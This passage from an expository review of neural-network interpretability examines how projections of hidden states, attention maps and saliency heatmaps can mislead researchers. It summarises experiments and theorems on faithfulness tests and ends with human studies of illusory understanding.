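a(i,j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

where the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The keys and queries therefore determine where the layer "looks". Friedman and colleagues plotted those of the second layer along their leading singular vectors, which are much like principal components.

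The plots suggested a simple algorithm. A dot's direction from the origin corresponded to nesting depth, and its distance from the origin corresponded to position in the string. The algorithm resembled a solution other researchers had written by hand, in which the first layer subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones to find the depth, and the second layer looks back for the latest open bracket at that depth. The first layer's attention and vectors were also consistent with this algorithm, although the vectors carried additional information about bracket type and position that the handwritten solution doesn't need.

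To test the simplification, Friedman and colleagues computed the singular vectors from 1,000 training strings, projected every second-layer key and query onto the first few vectors, and recalculated the attention weights. They measured how much the weights changed and how often the final prediction stayed the same. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets, so that the network could not infer the answer from nearby brackets.

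With four of the 32 dimensions, the proxy agreed with the original network almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with different bracket types. On strings with new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the proxy diverged from it considerably. Agreement also fell on strings nested more deeply than any in training, which the original got about 75% right. Anyone who checked the four-dimensional picture only on familiar patterns would have accepted it and then predicted failures that the network did not have.

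The proxy's mistakes indicate what the projection had discarded. On short strings with new patterns, the proxy tended to look at a position an even number of places away from the correct one. It had kept one of the leading directions, which separates odd depths from even ones, but lost finer distinctions, such as between depth 4 and depth 6. With eight dimensions, the proxy reproduced many of the original's errors at shallow depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

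Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres, so the problem is not limited to projection. They also plotted strings with deeper nesting and found the new depths roughly where one might expect them, though less clearly separated. But they concede that their analysis did not let them predict precisely where those depths would fall.

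### A simplification that does better than the network

Friedman and colleagues also tested a further simplification that required no data. The second layer of a network trained on this task gives almost all its weight to a single bracket, so they gave that bracket all the weight and the others none. This "one-hot" proxy was faithful to the network on both familiar and new patterns. On deeply nested strings, it was slightly more accurate than the network.

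On these strings, the original network often gave the correct bracket the largest weight but still answered wrongly because it also gave substantial weight to others. The one-hot proxy discarded that extra weight and so avoided some of the errors. A researcher who studied only this proxy would have overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting, while one who studied only the four-dimensional proxy would have underestimated how well it handled new patterns. The result also shows that a proxy can pass one out-of-distribution test, here new patterns, and fail another.

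### Code completion

Bracket strings are artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. These transformers had four layers, each with four attention heads (separate attention computations that run side by side). Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and looked at the characters that the original model predicted correctly.

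The proxies matched the original more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go, none of which had appeared in training. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. But no gap was visible on Java functions nested more deeply than the training examples. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other features of the context also indicate which bracket comes next, so damage to one head matters less.

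The gap was small when the network had to predict spaces or Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had occurred earlier in the function. The clearest case came from cutting a single head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. On repeated names, the proxy agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be part of an "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

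In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified and original networks showed no discernible gap in performance when the test used a verb in combinations that had not occurred in training, so a low-dimensional simplification does not always fail on unfamiliar inputs. The failures were worst where the network had to use one feature precisely, and mildest where several local cues pointed to the same answer. All the networks were small by present standards. Friedman and colleagues point out that simplifying a whole circuit at once, rather than one head, might produce larger errors.

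### Features that the leading components miss

Friedman and colleagues consider two explanations for the gaps. The first is that they fitted the singular vectors to data with nesting at most ten deep, so directions that encode greater depths could not appear. If so, fitting them to more varied data might help. The second is that a feature present in the data may account for too little variance to appear in the leading components.

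Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied when that happens in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The remaining inputs were noise. The network reported both features perfectly on new data. Each feature determined exactly one output, so they were equally important.

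To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, they predicted the hidden states of the last hidden layer from the feature's value alone, using linear regression. If h is a hidden state measured from the average and ĥ is the prediction, the share of variance that the feature explains is roughly

R² = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h|²)

The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. A PCA plot of the hidden states showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed within each cluster. Lampinen and colleagues remark that a viewer might think the network was doing something quite simple.

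The proxy test contradicted that impression. With only the top two components kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until at least four were kept. Deleting the top components instead reduced accuracy less on the hard feature than on the easy one. A trained network can thus behave like the earlier toy case, in which a plot captured nearly all the variance but omitted the number that determined the output.

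They also intervened on each feature by taking the difference between the hidden states that the regression predicted with the feature present and with it absent, then adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference. By shifting every hidden state along the easy feature's direction, they could reverse all the network's answers about that feature without changing any about the hard one. The hard feature's direction worked the same way unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift, because the hidden states for its two values were closer together.

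The imbalance was partly due to the order of training, and it narrowed when the network was taught the hard feature first. The remaining gap largely disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. A network can compute the hard feature in many ways, and its hidden states may encode the steps rather than the result. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers, features that had to be output earlier tended to take up more variance.

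As Lampinen and colleagues added more easy features, the plots got worse, with the hard feature moving to later and later principal components. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA with only one easy feature, but with enough of them its plots also showed sharp clusters for the easy features and little sign of the hard one.

The bias varies with architecture and training settings, so readers cannot correct for it by assuming that whatever a plot omits must be difficult. In networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of a single object, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, whereas residual networks (the family that includes ResNet50) represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour more easily. In the binary task, some combinations of training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

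### Directions whose meaning changes with the dataset

People often name an axis of a scatterplot by looking at the inputs at its ends. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent method on BERT, an earlier language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The paper looks for the sentences that give the highest values to one of these numbers, "neuron 221" in the final layer.

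The top sentences from each dataset showed a pattern that would have been convincing on its own. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, which suggested a neuron for song titles. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave sets of ten sentences to annotators, who did not know whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Two annotators independently found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, and the annotators also agreed that there was a pattern for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions. A clear pattern in a direction's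 top-scoring sentences is therefore no reason to think that the network uses that direction for anything in particular.

The main cause is geometrical. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include a few on the same subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, and the sentences furthest along a direction in one region have little to do with those furthest along it in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues first showed these regions in a UMAP plot. They then trained a linear classifier on the full 768-dimensional hidden states, and it told the datasets apart with high accuracy, which in this case supported what the plot showed.

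Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, which is possible because a single direction may have several.

Some directions in BERT do seem to keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. A pattern found in one dataset therefore usually does not reflect a general meaning.

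Their remedy is to check an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less prone to the illusion because it draws its examples from a mixed corpus and studies neurons that predict a specific next word. It acknowledges that a neuron might still respond most strongly to one kind of text, in which case the examples would all come from the same part of the corpus.

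### Comparisons with untrained networks

A pattern in the hidden states may also come entirely from the inputs rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which experimenters put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

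The paper reproduces the mistake by running 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, extracting principal components at each layer, and checking which components correlate with whether a review is positive. Some passed the usual p < 0.05 threshold, as about one in twenty would by chance. A plot along one of these components might show a slight separation between positive and negative reviews, even though the network had learned nothing. The paper calls this the easy case because a standard correction for multiple tests removes these spurious correlations.

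In harder cases, the pattern in an untrained network is real and strong. The control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to repeat an analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies and m is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 copies are enough to bring it just below 0.05. The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from hidden states. If a linear probe succeeds, some direction separates the property's values, and a reader hopes to see the same separation in a scatterplot.

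Probes on every layer of the trained BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The random copies probably do well because the words themselves already carry much of the information about sentiment and part of speech. Random layers mix the numbers but tend to keep different inputs apart, much as a random projection does, so a probe can still tell "wonderful" from "dreadful".

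Training made a clearer difference in the third experiment, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model was Pythia-160m, a small language model, and the random copies kept its trained word vectors. Probes on those vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. In the trained model, R² rose slightly, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies. The word vectors therefore already contained much of the geographic information, and the trained layers added to it.

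The same control would help with scatterplots. A plot of the trained network's hidden states means little without one from an untrained copy, which indicates whether training produced the pattern. But the trained network may still use a feature that appears in both plots. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and their intervention showed that the trained network did use it. Testing whether a network relies on a pattern requires changing the pattern and observing the output.

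### Circles and curves that passed the test

Interventions have supported some low-dimensional pictures, especially when the feature itself has few dimensions. Days of the week are a simple example. If we number them from 0 (Sunday) to 6 (Saturday) and place day n on a circle at the angle 2πn/7, adding three days means turning by three sevenths of a circle. Saturday is then next to Sunday, whereas on a straight line they would be at opposite ends. The same arrangement works for modular addition in general, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock.

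Researchers have found circles of this kind in small networks trained on modular addition and in language models' hidden states for days of the week. In both cases, altering the circular part of the representation affected the networks' answers. A circle fits in a plane, so a well-chosen flat picture can show it without distortion.

Even a correct circle leaves the computation open. Friedman and colleagues note that later studies found several qualitatively different algorithms in small networks that perform modular addition. The mathematics makes this unsurprising. From two points on the circle at angles α and β, a network could find the angle of the sum by multiplying coordinates, since

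cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network could also add the two points as vectors. Their sum lies along the line at angle (α + β)/2, which contains nearly the same information. Both methods start from the same circle, so a plot of the circle doesn't show which one the network uses.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026) studied a curve in a much larger network, Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task was to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how many remain, and whether the next word will fit.

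"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" found that the hidden states represent the character count along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Early in the computation, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find its place on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles to one another, so that a flat boundary can separate cases where it should break the line from cases where it should not.

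Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening in the network. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and called them "visual illusions" by analogy with human vision. These results are stronger evidence than an orderly plot, and they meet Leavitt and Morcos's demand for a claim about what the network does when something changes. However, they concern one feature in one task and do not imply that a few dimensions would capture everything else in the same hidden states.

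*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a complementary test for the same kind of curve, which removes the pictured directions instead of keeping only them. The test averages the hidden states for each character count, finds the leading principal components of those averages, and removes those components from the fifth layer. If the model uses the curve, its line breaks should become less accurate.

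*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing even if the network normally uses it. Inserting a pattern can also mislead, by activating a pathway that is normally idle. The paper also cites work in which causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a direction can affect the output, but weaker evidence that the accompanying explanation of the computation is the only one that fits.

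The line-breaking experiments in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* also give a reason not to judge a network by how regular its curve looks. One version of the model was trained further on the task itself, and another was trained to move its representations of character counts towards an idealised helix. Across counts from 20 to 300, the helix-trained version matched the intended geometry better (R² of 0.34 against 0.19), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the task-trained version.

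## Testing heatmaps against the network

Researchers can put a projected hidden state back into a network and see whether the output changes. Most heatmaps can't be tested this way, because they hold scores about an input rather than values the network computes with. Researchers instead change the network's weights, training data or input, and check whether the heatmap and the network respond consistently with each other. Attention weights are an exception because the network does compute with them, which matters in the dispute over them.

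### Gradient, integrated-gradient and attention maps

Let S(x) be a network's score for some class when the input is an image x with pixels x₁, x₂ and so on. A gradient map gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ

The sensitivity described earlier, the slope of the score with respect to a pixel, is reliable only for tiny changes, and it can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the image has one pixel, with value x = 2, and the score is the smaller of x and 1. The slope at x = 2 is zero, yet turning the pixel down to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

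Integrated gradients avoids this problem by looking at the whole path from a baseline b, often a black image, to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x)

In the example, with b = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, so the pixel's value is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the score. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b). A related method that needs less computation, "gradient times input", multiplies each pixel by the gradient at x alone.

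Two other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the calculation runs back through the layers. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting maps.

An attention map for text colours each word by its attention weight. The networks in the dispute described below compute each word's weight αₜ by comparing its hidden state hₜ with a single query vector, then pass the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ to the last layer. The colour shows the weight given to the hidden state at that word, which in most networks also contains information about the surrounding words.

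### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, block by block from the output down to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

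Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The old and new maps still ranked the pixels similarly when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the object's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is.

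Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of properly trained networks. But for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and the digit's shape was clearly visible in integrated-gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, although they didn't test this with analysts.

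An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network with a single convolutional layer. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are active. All nine are in the same state in a uniform patch of the image, but they differ along an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

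The map of the skin-lesion classifier described earlier was a plain gradient map, a type that passes the test. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of comparing heatmaps from trained and random networks depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A correct map of the trained network will highlight it, and a map of a random network may reasonably do so too, so we can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are.

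They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the right map and expected a random network's map to differ. In one, they paired two small photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons, and the network had to name only the item from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, and so did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation does respond to the weights, and that the test may be too weak to separate one method from another. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that a method never responds to the weights.

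Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) wrote *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* in response to a conflict between two tests of heatmaps. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest heatmap scores, one after another, and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation was much better than the gradient or integrated gradients at finding patches that mattered to the output, although it had done worse than both on the randomisation test.

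Part of the conflict comes from the usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the measure counts them as very different. A method that produced nothing but noise would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

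The other part comes from the network, which randomisation changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, whether trained or random, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Residual networks also have connections that copy activations past each layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map need not change much.

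Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. If two equally large sets of units connect to the next layer through random weights, and one set is at least ten times as active as the other, the less active set has only about a 3% chance of contributing more, by Binder and colleagues' formula.

They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights, not as a way to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image transformer built to be interpretable, and found low rank correlations between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't establish that, because maps of random noise would also have produced low correlations.

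### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to blank out the pixels that a map highlights and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But blanked images are unlike the network's training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%, which shows that most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

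Their test, remove-and-retrain, builds on this result. For each heatmap method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five ResNet-50s from scratch at each level. The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the more accuracy should drop. As controls, they also removed randomly chosen pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

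The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level and on all three datasets (general photographs, birds and food). None of them beat the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two variants did far better than random removal. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map helps only a little, and they leave the large improvement unexplained.

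Hooker and colleagues also tried the procedure on artificial data in which only four of 16 numbers carried information. They removed numbers in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the informative numbers, as it should. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would have made the worst ranking look good.

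Still, the retrained network differs from the one that produced the map. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map marks that pixel, the experimenter removes it, and the new network learns to use the other, so accuracy doesn't drop. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several levels of removal partly because of it. So although a sharp drop is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that the map is wrong about the original network.

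The test may also favour maps with large, smooth blobs. A network can fill in scattered gaps because neighbouring pixels are similar, but it cannot recover an object that has been removed completely. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than its own method, then closed the gap just by smoothing its own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind, linked to blurriness, and says that researchers still disagree about which evaluation measure to use.

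A good result would in any case concern the ranking of pixels across a whole dataset, not how well anyone interprets a single map.

### Small changes to the input

Two photographs that look identical and get the same label can have very different heatmaps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is barely visible. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important remained in the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, for integrated gradients and for a third method, DeepLIFT.

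For comparison, two random selections of 1,000 pixels from an image of about 50,000 would overlap by 2%, so the maps kept some of their detail but lost most of it, though their overall shape hardly changed. People can also deliberately alter an image so that its label stays the same but its map highlights a completely different area.

This happens because the map depends on the slope of the score function rather than its height. If δ is a small change to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a linear function, H is zero and the map never changes. A typical image network behaves more like a surface made of many flat facets, where a small step across a crease barely changes the height (the score) but abruptly changes the slope (the map).

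Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient map can be right both before and after the change, because it correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each point. They attribute the fragility to the network, not the method. Stability is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. An edge detector would do well on it, because faint noise hardly moves the edges in a photograph.

The experiment limits what someone can safely conclude from one heatmap. It isn't safe to conclude that the particular pixels highlighted matter in similar pictures, though the broader conclusion that something in that area matters holds up fairly well under random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't study which of these conclusions people draw.

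### The dispute over attention maps

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a network's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They tested networks that judged film reviews, sorted news articles, identified diagnoses in hospital notes, answered questions and decided whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, so each word's hidden state also reflects the words around it.

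They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that about 70% of the pairs agree. The average τ between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The average between attention and the effect of deleting a word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Attention agreed with the gradient much better, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that computes each hidden state from one word alone. This suggests that the disagreement comes largely from mixing context into the hidden states. Once the hidden state at "was" contains information about "waste", we can no longer tell from a high weight on "was" which word mattered.

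To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For one film review, the network gave most of its attention to "waste" and output 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

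Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this procedure separates the weights from the parameters that compute them and treats each weight as if it could vary on its own. The network might never produce the substitute weights. Instead, they propose training an entire network to make the same predictions with different attention. They also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one available. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they partly accept the finding that attention agrees only weakly with other measures, but hold that the earlier work doesn't disprove that attention is useful for interpretation.

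Much of this disagreement depends on what the map is supposed to explain. Swapping the attention weights is the right way to test whether they determined a particular output, just as swapping was the right test for simplified hidden states, and for that film review the claim that they did fails. Weights the network would never produce are irrelevant to the weaker claim that a trained network tends to give weight to certain kinds of word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* cites work that supports a claim of this weaker kind, in which attention in transformers follows the syntax of the sentence. But a person who sees "waste" highlighted in a bad review will probably take it as the reason for the verdict, and the weights alone don't justify that conclusion.

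*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the network's decision flipped. Attention weights combined with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone.

The same paper calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The tests on networks don't measure plausibility or its effects. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies that tested people, found that heatmaps sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it worse.

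### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

Users of integrated gradients often count two of its properties as strengths. It is complete, meaning that the values it assigns to the features (for images, the pixels) add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. It is also linear, so if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value that its own function alone would give it. SHAP, a popular method that compares the input with a set of other examples, also has both properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the output of such methods can be worthless for some common questions.

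The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the feature's attribution to be f(1) − f(0). One network computes f(t) = t. The output of another rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1.5 at t = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at t = 1. The attribution is 1 in both networks, but a slight increase in the feature raises the first network's score and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many features, because a score can be a sum of functions like these.

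For the general theorem, imagine a user who wants to answer a yes-or-no question about how the score behaves as one feature varies near the input, and who applies some fixed rule to the attribution. Let the rule's sensitivity be the probability that it says yes when the answer is yes, and its specificity the probability that it says no when the answer is no, each taken for the network on which the rule does worst. Then for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

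sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets exactly 1.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

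This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce the functions that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve and the baseline is suitably chosen, they proved that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. They tested how well each method's scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.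 The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they give little evidence about whether a bright region, which is what people look at, would have been a better guide.

Despite the theorem, a complete attribution still divides the difference in scores correctly, just as the full Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-50 divides the class score among locations. Most common methods also describe linear networks correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient perfectly measures sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, because they add up to 1 and not to a difference in scores. It does imply that even experts can't get an answer from the map alone if the map doesn't contain it. Experiments can test whether readers try to.

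*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair. The proof, which has been checked by computer, assumes only that there are equally good models that rank the features differently. If one model relies on the first of two near-duplicates and another relies on the second, a ranking faithful to both models has to change between them, and a fixed ranking is wrong about at least one. This limits what a heatmap can tell us about the data or the task, though it may still be correct about the particular network that produced it.

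Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering specific questions by running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether the output ever changes by at least ε when one feature varies by up to δ, the user tries n random values in that range. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

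and false alarms never occur. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect of a single pixel more than 90% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark on an X-ray, the same assurance takes roughly 20,000 runs.

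## Experiments on people who read the pictures

Even a heatmap that fails every test of whether it reflects its network won't mislead readers who give it little weight. An experiment can therefore reveal illusory understanding only if it measures both readers' confidence and their accuracy. Some experiments measure only one of these.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used everyday objects to measure the gap between felt and actual understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.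 Then they rated their understanding again.

People claimed to understand more before they had to explain than afterwards. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so general overconfidence does not fully account for it. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower on a second measurement, could contribute to the drop. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes to regression part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, a related finding that most non-experts overestimate their skills, though how large a part is disputed. But regression should also affect ratings of facts and procedures, which fell less.

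Psychologists have proposed several causes of illusory understanding. People who can name a system's main parts tend to assume they know how the parts work, and they seldom practise giving explanations that would correct this assumption. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also judge whether they understand how a device works by the easier question of whether they know how to operate it. Someone looking at a heatmap could similarly mistake being able to read its colours for understanding the network's computation.

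### Colours over a table of loans

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with a predicted risk of default. SHAP determined each cell's colour, which was red if the value raised the predicted risk, blue if it lowered the risk, and stronger for larger effects. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The model was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, so the study concerns heatmaps but not neural networks.

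The 107 online participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale five times: after studying the predictions alone, after exploring the colours, after writing an explanation of the model, after a test in which they had to predict its output, and after seeing their test results. Another 40 people skipped the first stage and did the rest with a moderator on a video call. The average ratings were as follows.

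| Group | Predictions alone | With colours | After explaining | After the test | After seeing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online (107) | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 3.64 |
| Moderated (40) | – | 4.60 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

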